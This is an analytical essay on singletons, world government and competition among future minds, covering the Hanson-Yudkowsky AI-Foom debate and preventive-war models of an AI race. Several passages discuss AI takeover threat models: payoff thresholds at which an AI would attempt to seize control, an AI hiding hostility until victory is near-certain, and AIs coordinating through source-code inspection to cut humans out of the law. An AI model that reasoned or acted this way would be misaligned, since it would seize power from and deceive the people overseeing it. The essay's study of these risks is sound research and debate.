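Bostrom answered the objection that a singleton would have to forbid experimentation by arguing that it could allow it, since it would keep the power to intervene later if a development turned malignant. Until then, it would need to restrain only the competitors that left eudaemonic agents with less.

Assadi instead distinguishes competition set up for a purpose from competition that arises from uncoordinated actions. Businesses competing for customers and politicians competing for votes can be part of a future that people have chosen. But competition set up for a good purpose can still be dangerous. An agency might create a market for emulated workers to make everyone richer, and the market might still favour workers who cared about nothing except work.

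An agency that judged each new kind of mind in advance would make many mistakes. Suppose people propose a million designs, of which one in 1,000 would eventually displace eudaemonic agents. A test catches 99% of the dangerous designs and wrongly rejects 5% of the harmless ones. It would block 990 dangerous designs and 49,950 harmless ones, so only about 2% of the blocked designs would be dangerous. Ten dangerous designs would still get through. A stricter threshold would let fewer through but block even more harmless ones.

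The agency would then have to rely on intervening later, as Bostrom suggested. Suppose it notices a dangerous type when there is one such agent for every 1,000 others. If the type grows half a percentage point a year faster than everyone else, the agency has almost 1,400 years before the two groups are equal in number. If the type's numbers double every month relative to everyone else's, the agency has ten months.

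The slow case gives officials plenty of time, but they may not recognise the danger. After a century, there would be only about 1.6 dangerous agents for every 1,000 others, and the change could look like a passing fashion. In the fast case, the danger would be obvious, but a legislature that took a year to act would be too late. The agency could limit how fast any new type may copy itself until the agency has observed it for long enough. This would allow much experimentation, although inventors of safe designs would also have to wait.

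Regulation can create new selection pressure. If the agency subsidises minds that enjoy themselves, it favours minds that can pass as eudaemonic using the fewest resources. Impostors that used fewer resources on a convincing display than genuine eudaemonic agents used on enjoyment would grow slightly faster and eventually outnumber them, as the group exempt from the tax did in the earlier example.

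The agency could keep improving its test. Bostrom's auditors could inspect minds directly, which would make a false display much harder to maintain. But they would have to know which physical or computational features make enjoyment real, and keep up with minds that were also changing. Variation would not necessarily restart the whole process Bostrom feared, since a good agency could keep correcting it, but the agency would have to do so for as long as new kinds of mind appeared.

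Slowing all change would not remove this burden. Assadi argues that technology now changes too quickly for selection to spread the institutions and practices best suited to any one level of technology. If technology stagnated, the same traits would remain advantageous long enough for selection to spread them. An agency that slowed change might therefore face fewer surprises but stronger selection for whatever its rules happened to reward.

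### Decay without replacement

Hanson was already worried about permanent bad government in about 2010, when he wrote on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that a world government could preserve itself even if it was harmful, because it would face no outside threats. But he thought the first attempt would more likely end badly, because large organisations tend to promise more than they can deliver and a world government could not win loyalty by uniting people against foreigners. He expected many people to vow "never again" afterwards, and advised supporters to improve methods of governing before trying. His two predictions are in tension, since a government that people can reject has not become permanent.

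Hanson's *Will World Government Rot?* (November 2021) gives the more general argument about decay described earlier. Older firms grow more slowly, which fits his account, but one study he cites found that a firm's chance of dying does not depend on its age. Other studies found that innovation falls sharply when very few firms dominate an industry. These studies support a fear of monopoly more directly than a theory of ageing, because a new monopoly could have the same problem as an old one.

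Hanson acknowledged that people can sometimes renew an old system. The emperor Justinian reorganised and simplified Roman law, and Napoleon later adapted the result, which European conquests then spread around the world. A reader of Overcoming Bias replied that a government can replace decayed laws one part at a time, without a revolution. The Roman example only partly supports this, because Justinian worked within an existing empire but Napoleon adapted the code more than 1,200 years later in a different state.

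Renewal also has to be nearly complete to work over very long periods. Suppose an agency loses 1% of its effectiveness each year and overhauls itself every 50 years. If each overhaul restores everything lost since the previous one, the agency's average effectiveness stays at about 79% of the original level forever. If each overhaul leaves a tenth of that loss unrepaired, effectiveness just after an overhaul falls to 45% of the original level after 1,000 years and to less than 2% after 5,000. Competing states would not need such thorough repairs if more effective states regularly replaced those that had decayed.

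Simple rules would make repairs easier. If any of 1,000 rules can affect any other, lawmakers must consider 499,500 pairs. If the rules are divided into 100 groups of ten, so that rules interact only within their group and each group interacts with the others as a unit, the number of pairs falls to 9,450. This supports Hanson's suggestion that simple, modular institutions might decay less. It also supports a reader's proposal that a world government should deal with planetary threats, guarantee human rights, and leave nearly everything else to smaller bodies. If one of these failed, others could take over its work. The central body would still need some way to repair itself.

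AI offers another possible remedy. Assadi points out that AI systems need not age or die, and people might be able to restore a system to an earlier state if its goals drifted. This could prevent some of the changes that occur when human officials retire and their successors disagree with them. But software is one of Hanson's main examples of decay. Restoring an old version would recover its original goals and code but would not make it better suited to new conditions.

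In *Why Excess Regulation?*, Hanson (2026) continues to study systems that adapt at different speeds. He describes the world as many connected systems, such as firms, nations and cultures, and compares how quickly each can find and adopt better alternatives. He argues that if these systems influenced one another equally, the faster ones would tend to tame and drive the slower ones. A singleton would make that influence very unequal. Its population might adapt quickly but could never replace the agency that governed it.

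Without rivals, a single world agency could decay unpunished, but that does not prove it must decay. A reader of Overcoming Bias made a similar point about Hanson's view of modern culture, arguing that weak selection may cause decay but is not itself decay. An agency could stay effective through elections, independent research or competition among its own departments, though no government in history has done so for thousands of years without a neighbour.

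Even institutions that work well can outlast their founders' understanding. Assadi quotes John Adams, who predicted in 1787 that America's new institutions would last for thousands of years and that, if they began badly, only an accident would return them to the right path. Americans have amended their constitution 27 times since then, so he may have underestimated later generations. A singleton could protect a few basic rules and leave the rest open to amendment, but it would be especially hard to decide which group should include its definition of a eudaemonic agent. Founders could not foresee every kind of mind that might deserve protection, so later generations would need to revise the definition, but fitness-maximisers would have more to gain from changing it than from changing almost any other rule.

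## The 2008 debate over central control and competition

In late 2008, Hanson, who had doubts about a world agency, and Yudkowsky, who hoped for one, debated for about a month on Overcoming Bias, the blog they shared. Carl Shulman and the economist James Miller contributed guest posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) later collected the posts, along with Hanson's and Yudkowsky's own comments. "Foom" was their word for a very rapid rise in an AI's abilities. Much of the debate was about whether one AI could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world, but the two men also disagreed about whether anyone should want a singleton.

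According to Kaj Sotala, who summarised the debate for the book, Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that some people should already be working on making it friendly. They differed most over the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning. Hanson put it below 1% and Yudkowsky above 10%.

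Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which uses its tools to improve its tools and keeps the results secret until it can dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team showed the public the first computer mouse in 1968. Engelbart understood early how computers could help people build better computers, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson attributed this to good tools needing thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, and he asked why a small AI team should do any better.

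### Total war or winner takes all

Hanson discussed the politics of such a race in *Total Tech Wars*, posted on 29 November. Yudkowsky had imagined a state that develops emulated researchers one day before its rivals and uses advanced nanotechnology to speed them up a hundred thousand times within an hour. Shulman had added that a government with loyal emulations could disarm the world's dictatorships and create a singleton, partly to prevent the wasteful race for the stars.

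Hanson objected that any new technology helps some people more than others, so anyone can describe it as a war. People who believe their rivals want total victory stop sharing, suppress dissent and devote everything they have to winning. Their rivals notice and do the same. In his view, a total war exists as soon as any substantial group believes it does. Most conflicts today happen within systems of peace and property, where winners seldom do the losers much harm. He wanted the firms that made emulations to stay within those systems. He also thought governments had wasted a lot of money on technologies they supposedly had to develop first.

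He did not deny that one group might win enormous wealth. If computers were already cheap when a group made the last breakthrough in modelling brain cells, its emulations would cost far less than human workers. If the modelling came first, emulations would replace workers gradually as computers became cheaper.

Yudkowsky disliked the phrase "total tech war" and preferred "winner take all", which need not involve any fighting. He argued that the danger depends on how steeply technology progresses. If progress is smooth, nobody can take over even if developers keep secrets. If it is moderately steep, a secretive developer can pull ahead through compound growth, but sharing prevents this. If there are cliffs, a single discovery may let one developer take over even after everyone has shared all they knew. Fear of a war can create one only when progress is moderately steep. Yudkowsky thought that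 this was probably the case for nanotechnology but that AI had cliffs.

This limits Hanson's argument without refuting it. Talk of taking over the world could still start a needless struggle if AI is not winner-take-all, although peaceful talk would not prevent a winner-take-all outcome if it is. Hanson replied that Yudkowsky needed a very good argument if he thought AI was far more winner-take-all than any earlier technology.

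### Why Yudkowsky wanted a singleton

Yudkowsky answered the next day with *Singletons Rule OK*. He defined a winner-take-all technology as one that tends to give some local group or machine the option of becoming a singleton. He treated this as a separate question from whether it takes the option and how it then behaves. An AI that cared only about making paperclips would take it and use people's atoms as raw material. But he thought some other possible minds with the same option would not kill people, reprogram them or tell them how to live. A singleton of that kind would have little in common with a human government.

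He found the future without a singleton "obviously abhorrent". Many powers able to attack one another would spend huge resources on defence, and without a central system of property rights they would race to burn the cosmic commons. He also worried about what the owners of vast computers might do in private, such as a serial killer's descendant who keeps a septillion captive minds in a star-powered computer and can hold off any rescuer. Preventing slavery everywhere requires something that can enforce a rule against it in every place.

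The worry about captive minds differs from Bostrom's worry about harmful selection. A few cruel owners might not affect which kinds of mind become most common, so a policy that stopped harmful selection could still leave their victims without help. But the example also counts against a singleton, because if it went bad it could hold everyone captive, with no one left to rescue them.

Yudkowsky's preference did not depend on a sudden rise in AI's abilities. If minds could not improve themselves fast enough to take over, he would have wanted emulations to set up a constitutional "operating system" for their world, with a majority vote controlling its most basic settings. He thought that any satisfactory future needed either a singleton or certain stable rules that held everywhere.

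He then asked Hanson what he would want if AI turned out to be winner-take-all. Hanson said that if he knew he was in a total war, he would fight for himself or for those who most shared his values. Yudkowsky complained that this was not a plan, and that Hanson should be looking for ways to avoid the war. Hanson answered that, given Yudkowsky's assumptions, he might well join his coalition. He also conceded that people might want a singleton if they could choose the kind, but he worried that creating one might require a total war.

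His objection here was therefore to the drawbacks of establishing central control. He did not compare the drawbacks of running a singleton with the losses from the selection it would prevent, although his later posts on the decay of world government are relevant to that comparison.

A simple model shows why the probability p that a sudden takeover is possible mattered so much. Suppose that preparing a benevolent takeover brings a benefit B if a sudden takeover is possible and nothing otherwise, while announcing the plan causes conflict that does harm C either way. The plan is then worthwhile only when pB is greater than C. If C is a twentieth of B, the plan is worthwhile at 10%, the bottom of Yudkowsky's range, but not at 1%, the top of Hanson's.

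Yudkowsky and Hanson also meant different things by war. Yudkowsky pointed out that he had never stabbed anybody and that he cooperated with the world every time he shopped at a supermarket. Hanson was thinking of how a takeover would look to everyone else. In his analogy, a human who steps on an ant may hardly be trying, but an aware ant might consider it total war. If the human has badly underestimated the ant, announcing the intention to step on it could be a painful mistake. Miller suggested that Hanson was describing the years after the first emulations and Yudkowsky the days around an intelligence explosion, in which case both could be right if those periods were far apart.

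### Would competitors gamble everything?

In *Evolved Desires*, Hanson wrote that, roughly, the future will belong either to a singleton or to competing powers. To choose between them, people need to know what kind of creatures competition produces. Shulman had argued that competing lineages would value their final share of resources in direct proportion to its size. Such a lineage would value a 1% chance of winning the whole solar system as highly as dividing it peacefully and equally with 99 others, so it might readily start a terrible war.

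Hanson thought that evolution favoured more caution. A lineage's final size is its starting size multiplied by its growth factor in each period. Suppose a reckless lineage takes a gamble each round with an even chance of tripling its numbers or losing 80% of them. Its average growth factor is 1.6, so after 20 rounds its expected size is about 12,000 times its original size, but a few lucky runs account for that average. With ten wins and ten losses, the lineage shrinks to 0.6% of its original size (3^10 × 0.2^10). A cautious lineage that grows by 10% each round ends up 6.7 times larger than it began. Over many rounds, selection favours those who maximise the average logarithm of their growth, which makes them dislike large gambles.

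This attitude also makes takeovers less attractive. In another comment, Yudkowsky had given a hostile AI a payoff of 10 for trading with others and 1,000 for taking over the universe. Suppose a failed attempt leaves it with 1. An AI that maximises its expected payoff will attempt a takeover if its chance of success is above about 1%, while one that maximises the expected logarithm of its payoff needs a chance of more than one in three. Both will attempt it if success is nearly certain.

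Shulman replied that resources within reach are finite, so creatures that can plan ahead may see a battle for the solar system as one of the last that matters. Yudkowsky accepted that repeated gambles call for caution, but pointed out that creatures that value the final total in direct proportion to its size would also be cautious in such gambles, so selection would not weed them out. Hanson answered that such creatures would have to be quite sure a conflict was the last one before risking everything. He claimed only that competition need not produce reckless conquerors, and Shulman and Yudkowsky did not prove that it must.

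### The closing statements

In *Wrapping Up*, from early December, Hanson explained why he expected very different creatures to live together. People already cooperate with distant strangers because they dislike risk, war destroys the resources they are fighting over, and institutions enforce their agreements. AI developers could buy shares in one another's projects, so that each would gain if a rival won. They could also be required to show, perhaps through insurance, that they could pay for any harm their creations did, as he thought pit bull owners should be. Insurers would then have a reason to test AIs and slow their development when necessary. Hanson expected emulations to leave humans alive mainly because exterminating humans would threaten the institutions that kept peace among the emulations.

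Yudkowsky thought that human economies also rely on an evolved sense of honour, which AIs might lack. He argued that AIs could instead inspect one another's source code, and so could easily agree to cut slow, defenceless and unproductive humans out of the legal system. Hanson replied that economists understand well how selfish creatures can cooperate, and that it is hard to destroy one group while preserving the institutions that protect everyone else.

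Yudkowsky's point has some historical support. Free citizens of the United States enforced contracts and property rights among themselves for decades while they held millions of people in slavery. Hanson could answer that this arrangement ended in a civil war, but it lasted long enough to ruin many lives. The people it excluded were also doing valuable work, while humans in an AI economy might have less to offer.

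In *True Sources of Disagreement*, Yudkowsky complained that Hanson treated future minds as black boxes, much like humans but cheaper and more numerous. He wanted to examine how such minds would work inside. Neurons run at less than a millionth of the speed of transistors, and he saw no reason to think that the brain's software was any closer to the limits of what is possible. Hanson replied that any model for forecasting world trends has to leave out detail.

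Hanson's *Two Visions of Heritage* contrasted a world built up by countless small innovations with one in which a few geniuses create "a God to rule us all". Yudkowsky said this was not even a poor representation of his views. He then asked what good thing Hanson expected to exist in a future where almost nobody valued it. Hanson mostly replied with a forecast, saying he was describing the universe as it is, not as he wanted it to be. He offered one change in values he could accept: emulations might be only mildly upset by death while many recent copies of themselves lived on.

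In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky described a good singleton as one that would set up a world with better rules, fade into the background like a law of nature, and finally vanish when nobody needed it. But he thought that he had no right to program this preference into a machine, and that the machine should take its goals from humanity's extrapolated wishes. Hanson answered that choosing this procedure still imposed something Yudkowsky loved, and that many people would see it as an act of war. Yudkowsky compared this objection to calling George Washington a tyrant who happened to want democracy.

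Yudkowsky and Hanson came closer to agreement in their last exchange. In *Not Taking Over the World*, Yudkowsky asked what Hanson would do with unlimited power, since doing nothing would also be a choice. Hanson compared the power to a magic ring that others were about to seize. He said that if no deal was possible and he thought he would use the ring better than whoever would otherwise take it, he would take it, think very carefully and ask for advice. He had no complaint about Yudkowsky's plans for the ring and was glad that somebody was making them. He still objected that people who overestimated the chance of such a scenario would neglect more likely ones.

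### How local and how sudden

Hanson estimated in *What Core Argument?* that an AI would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude, or about 60 doublings, to go from unimportant to able to take over the world. To do so in a week, it would have to double every 2.8 hours. Yudkowsky said Hanson had misread him. He expected some years of work to bring an AI to a critical point, followed by a rise of two to six orders of magnitude before it acquired nanotechnology. He added that his main argument would still hold if the rapid stage took two years.

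Hanson also expected rapid growth by today's standards. He guessed that an economy of emulations might double every week to every month. At that rate, 60 doublings would take between 14 months and five years, a range that includes Yudkowsky's two-year foom. They therefore disagreed mainly about whether the growth would happen inside one project or across the whole economy, and less about how fast abilities could grow.

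Hanson thought that progress in artificial intelligence would be widely shared because minds depend mostly on content, the many small things they know and can do, which accumulates slowly and spreads between developers. He thought one project could race ahead only if it made a series of powerful discoveries about the overall design of minds, each helping it find the next. Twenty discoveries that each doubled its power would multiply that power only about a millionfold, which he considered far too little. Yudkowsky argued that a human brain is only four times as large as a chimpanzee's, yet humans came to dominate the planet. Hanson credited this mostly to culture, which let humans accumulate discoveries.

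Hanson and Yudkowsky also drew on different historical cases. Hanson compared AI with the arrival of humans, farming and industry, and observed that the gains had spread more equally each time. Yudkowsky preferred to compare it with the origin of life and the arrival of human minds, because each brought a new way of producing complex designs. Hanson called his own comparison a weak guide, and both men had too few cases to settle the matter.

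They debated the question again in 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. Yudkowsky reported an analysis by Shulman in which a firm whose emulations ran 10% faster than anyone else's would soon control the whole market. Hanson replied that products compete in many ways and that a firm seldom leads in all of them. Yudkowsky agreed that this was true in practice, but only because markets are inefficient. He recalled a study that found fivefold differences in productivity between factories, and that the worst factories took ten years to close. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards, when many more people were undecided.

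A contributor to Econlib (2016) agreed with Yudkowsky that an AI might hide its hostility until it was almost certain to win, but thought Hanson had won the argument about sudden gains. The development of large language models has since given some support to both men. Hanson had dismissed as "pure fantasy" the idea of reaching human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture, and developers have made great advances by doing something close to that. But the data are an enormous store of human content, and several rival companies learned to use it at about the same time, which is closer to the shared progress Hanson expected.

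Secrecy reduces the time others have to react. Hanson noted that if a foom took two years and became visible after one, the world would have a year to destroy the AI. Yudkowsky answered that people had previously kept secrets for two years. A project that needed billions of dollars' worth of computers would be harder to hide than one in a basement, though others might still not know how capable its AI was.

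### Law instead of shared values

Hanson developed his alternative to a singleton in *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 post. He had asked his students what sort of robots they would like, and most wanted them weak, stupid and short-lived. At a workshop after that year's Singularity Summit, two dozen experts were willing to accept powerful robots, but mostly agreed that it was very important for robots to have the right values. Hanson thought both groups had missed something more important.

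Hanson compared the choice to moving abroad. Someone forced to leave home would look for a country with useful products, demand for their skills and little crime, and would not worry much about how its people answered surveys about values. While robots are roughly as able as humans, people should want capable partners who obey the law. Once robots are vastly more capable, people will be like pensioners choosing a country to retire to, with few skills to sell but able to live well if the inhabitants respect their property. Hanson thought this would be safest if the robots kept the peace among themselves with the same law they used with humans.

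*Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson's reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, applied the same reasoning to Chalmers's warning that humans might not survive an AI merely indifferent to them. Hanson divided people's fears of robots into a dislike of strangers, the fear that richer robots would outbid them, and the fear of war and theft. He argued that trade, contracts and treaties already keep peace between strangers who do not share values. Different values can even reduce competition, since people who prefer mountain views do not bid for houses by the sea. He conceded that robots' values mattered and that war remained possible. To reduce the danger, he wanted humans and robots to live among each other, so that natural alliances would include both.

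Hanson noted that when cars replaced horses, most horses could not earn enough to pay for their keep. Humans, unlike horses, can own property. Suppose someone has $10,000 invested when the economy starts to double every month. If the investment keeps pace, it is worth about $41 million after a year. If the owner spends enough that it doubles only every two months, it is worth $640,000 after a year, but its share of the economy has fallen by a factor of 64. Hanson would consider this a comfortable retirement, while Bostrom would consider the shrinking share a disaster if humans and their descendants were the only eudaemonic agents.

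The retirement also depends on property rights surviving a lot of change. If they have a 1% chance of failing during each doubling of the economy, they have a 37% chance of surviving 100 doublings, which would take just over eight years at one doubling a month.

In *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a response on the forum LessWrong, a critic accepts that trading partners need not want the same things for themselves. But an AI could share a person's values in a stronger sense, by wanting that person to be happy. The critic argues that this would in principle be far better than trade, because the whole economy would be devoted above all to pleasing people. Hanson would have to answer on grounds of feasibility. A law that many kinds of mind find acceptable may be easier to achieve than a machine that cares about humans in the right way, but if both are possible, the machine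 offers much more.

A reader of *Prefer Law to Values* objected that fair markets have worked only where people prevented elites from cheating, so the law must include a way to stop anyone from centralising power. This requirement makes law harder to distinguish from a singleton. If rivals can together defeat any challenger and control which minds may multiply, their law is a singleton by Bostrom's definition, even without a central government. If they enforce only peace and property, their law is not a singleton, but fitness-maximisers can still lawfully outgrow everyone else. Hanson's proposal might therefore protect humans from theft and murder without preventing the gradual change that Bostrom feared.

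### Is a competitive future worth having?

The moral disagreement is clearest in Hanson's other well-known post from 2009, *This is the Dream Time*. He argued that the present is a brief, unusual period when people's lives are "far more dominated by consequential delusions", meaning false beliefs and unadaptive values that have real effects, than those of their ancestors or descendants. Wealth protects people from the results of their mistakes. He expected distant descendants to live in more fragmented societies, with slower growth, incomes nearer to subsistence and behaviour better suited to survival.

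*Wrapping Up* contains one reason to think that the forecast future, in which most people are poor, might still be good. Hanson expected that in his preferred emulation scenario, people would authorise copies on rented hardware only if they expected the copies to have lives worth living. If so, people could be poor without being miserable, and there might be an enormous number of lives worth living.

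How good this is depends partly on whether having more minds can make up for lower welfare per mind. Suppose a competitive future contains a trillion minds with a welfare of 1 each, where 0 is a life barely worth living, and a protected one contains ten billion minds with a welfare of 50 each. The competitive future has twice the total welfare, but the average welfare is 50 times lower. Someone who cares about the total should prefer the competitive future unless the chance that its minds feel nothing is above 50%. In Bostrom's first scenario, nobody is left to have a life worth living, so large numbers would not help.

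The test of a life worth living may also weaken over time, because the people who decide whether to make a copy would themselves have been selected for a willingness to work and multiply. They might sincerely approve of lives that Bostrom or Yudkowsky would consider empty. Hanson accepted that values would keep changing, as they had in the past, while Yudkowsky thought a future where nobody shared one's values would be worth very little. In 2012 Yudkowsky complained that Hanson regarded competition at bare subsistence as both inevitable and the way things should be. Hanson replied that this did not describe his position well.

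Hanson did not think people should leave everything to competition either. First Things' *The Delusional Future of Free Association* quotes a passage from the dream time essay in which he imagines descendants remembering "a few crucial coordination choices" about dangers such as nuclear weapons or rampaging robots. He thought our delusions might lead us to do something wonderful or horrible that would permanently change our descendants' options.

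Hanson has since come to worry about weak selection, fearing that a culture which escapes it may stop working. This differs from Bostrom's fear that selection would remove what people value. In *Dreamtime Drift*, written almost fifteen years after the original essay, Hanson said he had noticed the recent fall in cultural variety and selection pressure, but had not thought enough about how hard and painful returning to adaptive behaviour might be. The Generalist's *Modern Meditations* (2025) reports his view that today's world monoculture is a historical anomaly.

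### Later versions of the argument

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander took up the case against competition in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), where he names competition that makes everyone worse off after a god in Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*. In one of his examples, 1,000 fish farms share a lake and each could earn $1,000 a month, but each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so they all earn nothing. If every farm uses a filter that costs $300 a month, each earns $700. But an owner who switches off the filter earns $999 while the others earn $699, so every owner has a reason to switch theirs off, and they may all end up with nothing again.

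Alexander argued that spare resources have so far protected people from the worst effects of competition, and he borrowed Hanson's phrase "dream time" for the present period of plenty. He expected technology to remove this protection. Like Yudkowsky, he favored a remedy along the lines of a superintelligence that shares human values and controls competition everywhere. The fish farms, however, need only an enforceable rule about filters, which a local council could provide. To justify an authority over everything, Alexander also had to claim that some competition extends across the whole world, or eventually the universe.

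In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) started from a premise close to Hanson's, that AI improves step by step and no single system seizes power. Their conclusion was closer to Yudkowsky's, because they thought people could still lose control of their future, even without a war. They argued that economies, governments and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because they needed human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI replaces people in these roles, institutions lose a reason to respond to them, and firms or states that keep humans in charge may fall behind those that don't.

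This challenges Hanson's hope that humans could retire safely under a law shared with machines. Machines might keep the law because they need it among themselves, but gradually change it through ordinary politics until it no longer protected people who contributed nothing. Kulveit and colleagues proposed measuring how much influence humans still have and strengthening human control over institutions. Countries could begin such measures without a singleton, but a country that adopted them alone might fall behind its competitors, a problem Bostrom raised in his original argument for global reach.

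## Whether a world agency could be built without war, 2009 to 2013

Bostrom's agency would need power over every state to tax every fitness-maximiser. States could create it by treaty, or hand over their powers one at a time over many decades. One state could conquer the rest, or one state or company could gain such a large technological lead that nobody else could resist it. Even without conquest, these routes can lead to war, because a state that expects to lose its independence may prefer to fight while it still can. Hanson had warned in 2008 that merely planning for a takeover could start a total war. Over the next five years, several writers tried to work out what would make rivals fight and what might stop them.

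### Why a rising power cannot promise restraint

The account of preventive war in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, explains much of the danger, although he was not writing about world government. He began by asking why states fight at all, since wars destroy lives and wealth and both sides could nearly always do better by settling without fighting. Suppose two states dispute something worth 1, each has an even chance of winning a war, and the war would inflict losses worth 0.2 on each. Fighting is then worth 0.3 to each, so both would prefer any division that gave each more than 0.3.

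Fearon gave two main reasons why states might fight anyway. The first is that leaders know things about their own strength that they cannot or will not prove. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff thought his side had an even chance. Japan had better intelligence, but Russia had no reason to believe mere claims, and if Japan had explained how it planned to win, it might have ruined the plan. The builders of a secret AI would have a similar problem, since evidence of how far ahead they were could help others catch up.

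The second reason is a commitment problem, in which both sides would prefer a certain deal but one of them would later have a reason to break it. Suppose two states are dividing something worth 1 in each of ten periods, and the winner of a war keeps all of it from then on. A state that fights now has even odds and loses 0.2 through the war itself, so fighting is worth 4.8 to it (half of 10, minus 0.2). But in the next period its rival will be strong enough to win any war for certain. The rival can then take everything, and nobody will be able to hold it to a promise not to. The most it can credibly offer is the whole of the present period, which is worth only 1, so the declining state attacks. If the rival also loses 0.2 through the war, each state expects 4.8 from fighting, although an equal division in every period would have given each of them 5.

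A much smaller change in power can have the same effect. Fearon's own model has no last period, but states value each period at δ times the one before. If the rival's chance of winning is about to rise from p₁ to p₂, and war costs the declining state c, the declining state attacks when δp₂ − p₁ is greater than c(1 − δ)². With δ at 0.9, the whole future is again worth 10. With current odds even and a cost of 0.2, the declining state attacks if its rival's chance will rise above about 56%. Making the war ten times as costly raises that threshold only to about 58%.

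Real states are more patient than the model implies, since many powers have risen without anyone attacking them. One reason may be that the model assumes a war settles everything permanently, which real wars seldom do. The assumption fits a singleton much better. If the winner can prevent any later challenge, the loser gives up the whole future, and even a very destructive war may seem worthwhile.

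The declining state in this model fears the peace terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, rather than a future attack. Fearon assumed that each side knows the other's motives perfectly, so this fear does not come from a misunderstanding. A government that sincerely wanted to share the future would be easier to trust, but it would have to prove its sincerity to its rivals, and also prove that its successors or its machines would keep the promise.

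Fears of this kind contributed to the First World War. German leaders worried in 1914 that Russia's growing army would let it pursue a bolder policy in the Balkans and endanger Austria-Hungary. Russia could have promised to hold back, but Fearon thought such a promise so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. He thought the preventive motive made Berlin more willing to risk a war but did not cause the war by itself.

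Weapons that favour whoever strikes first create another commitment problem. Fearon compared the two sides to gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. If either of the two states in the first example has a 75% chance of winning when it attacks first, attacking first is worth 0.55 to each, and no division of a stake worth 1 can give both that much. Powell (2006) later argued that preventive and pre-emptive war both depend on the same basic mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power that makes an existing bargain unenforceable.

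### Giving up power in stages

Treaties and gradual integration face the same problem, because states would have to give up some of their bargaining power. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. Fearon reports that the Finns were reluctant largely because they expected him to use the islands to demand more. The result was the Winter War, which both governments had wanted to avoid. A state that gave a new world agency its weapons, or control of its research, would be weaker in every later dispute with it.

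Shifting power in smaller steps can help avoid war. Fearon noted that disputes over strategic territory lead to war in this way only if even the smallest possible transfer would change the odds abruptly. His model of preventive war is similar. With δ at 0.9 and a cost of 0.2, a rival that goes from even odds to certain victory in one step provokes an attack. If the same rise takes seven periods, the declining state never does better by attacking, provided the rival lets it have almost the whole stake while the rise continues. The rival also gains, because it avoids the cost of war and still ends up with everything.

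This favours gradual integration over a sudden takeover, although the declining state still eventually loses its independence. It would accept the bargain only if it valued the near future enough for near-term benefits to make up for that loss. A state that cared equally about every future century would be much harder to compensate.

A rising power could also share the sources of its strength. When one European power gained territory, others often expected "compensation", meaning gains of their own that kept the balance of power roughly even. Fearon observed that a rising state may want to give away some of its new strength because this can prevent an attack. The leading AI developer could similarly give its rivals working copies of its technology. Although this would spread a dangerous technology, it would be a firmer guarantee than Hanson's suggestion that rivals hold shares in one another's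 projects, because a singleton could overrule the courts that enforce those shares.

The Baruch Plan, which the United States proposed to the United Nations in 1946, would have given an international authority control over atomic energy. The United States wanted inspections and controls in place before it gave up its bombs, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs gone first. Each feared being the weaker side during the transition. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* notes that although the plan failed, states later agreed on test bans and rules against the spread of nuclear weapons. These narrower agreements reduced some dangers without creating anything like a singleton.

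### A lead of a few months

Some people who expected rapid progress in AI thought regulation would fail because countries compete, and pointed to failed efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009) examined how far the nuclear comparison holds. Shulman used "intelligence explosion" to mean a very fast transformation in which AIs at least as capable as skilled humans design their own successors.

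Two years later, Shulman and Armstrong (2011) developed the comparison. They were more concerned that AI would upset the balance of power by speeding up research than by improving weapons such as drones, because a state that lagged slightly behind could still rely on its nuclear deterrent. If AI made research a hundred times faster, a six-month lead would equal 50 years of progress at the old rate. They thought the leading power was much more likely to be able to disarm its nuclear rivals safely if it was many technological generations ahead than if it was one ahead.

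Gaps of this length have occurred before. The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. Spying helped the Soviet Union test its bomb sooner, and Britain had taken part in the American project. Shulman and Armstrong argued that after an intelligence explosion, the leader could make its monopoly permanent with far fewer deaths than if the United States had kept its nuclear monopoly after 1949.

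A takeover of this kind might therefore kill few people if nobody acted to stop it beforehand. But the easier the final step would be, the more reason rivals would have to attack in the months before it. In the earlier example, the declining state attacks because it knows what is coming. If it learns too late, there may be no war, but it will have had no say in what kind of singleton it gets.

A private company might not keep such a lead for long. *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, an essay circulated online, argues that unless powerful militaries are very naive, they will not leave advanced AI in private hands indefinitely. A race between companies could therefore become a race between states. The exceptions the essay considers are an unexpectedly early breakthrough, a project that stays hidden, and developers who move to a country where no government can seize their work.

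Shulman and Armstrong also worried about accidents. An AI that went wrong could kill everyone, but most of the benefit of being first would go to the winner, so each side would have a reason to accept more risk than was good for the world. The most optimistic or careless state would tend to lead. There is little historical evidence about how leaders would behave in this position. Scientists on the Manhattan Project considered whether a nuclear test might ignite the atmosphere, but their informal calculations suggested that this was extremely improbable, so nobody had to decide whether a decisive weapon was worth a serious risk of destroying humanity. A more formal analysis came only after the test.

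Shulman and Armstrong thought states had more to gain from an agreement on AI than from one on nuclear weapons, because a successful AI project anywhere would put every other state at risk. Nuclear deterrence had been stable enough that a new nuclear power was not an overwhelming threat. But AI would be harder to control. It promised enormous benefits and seemed to need only skilled researchers and computers, so inspectors would have to watch scientists and machines throughout each country. A state that secretly completed an intelligence explosion might also be beyond punishment, unlike one caught breaking a nuclear treaty.

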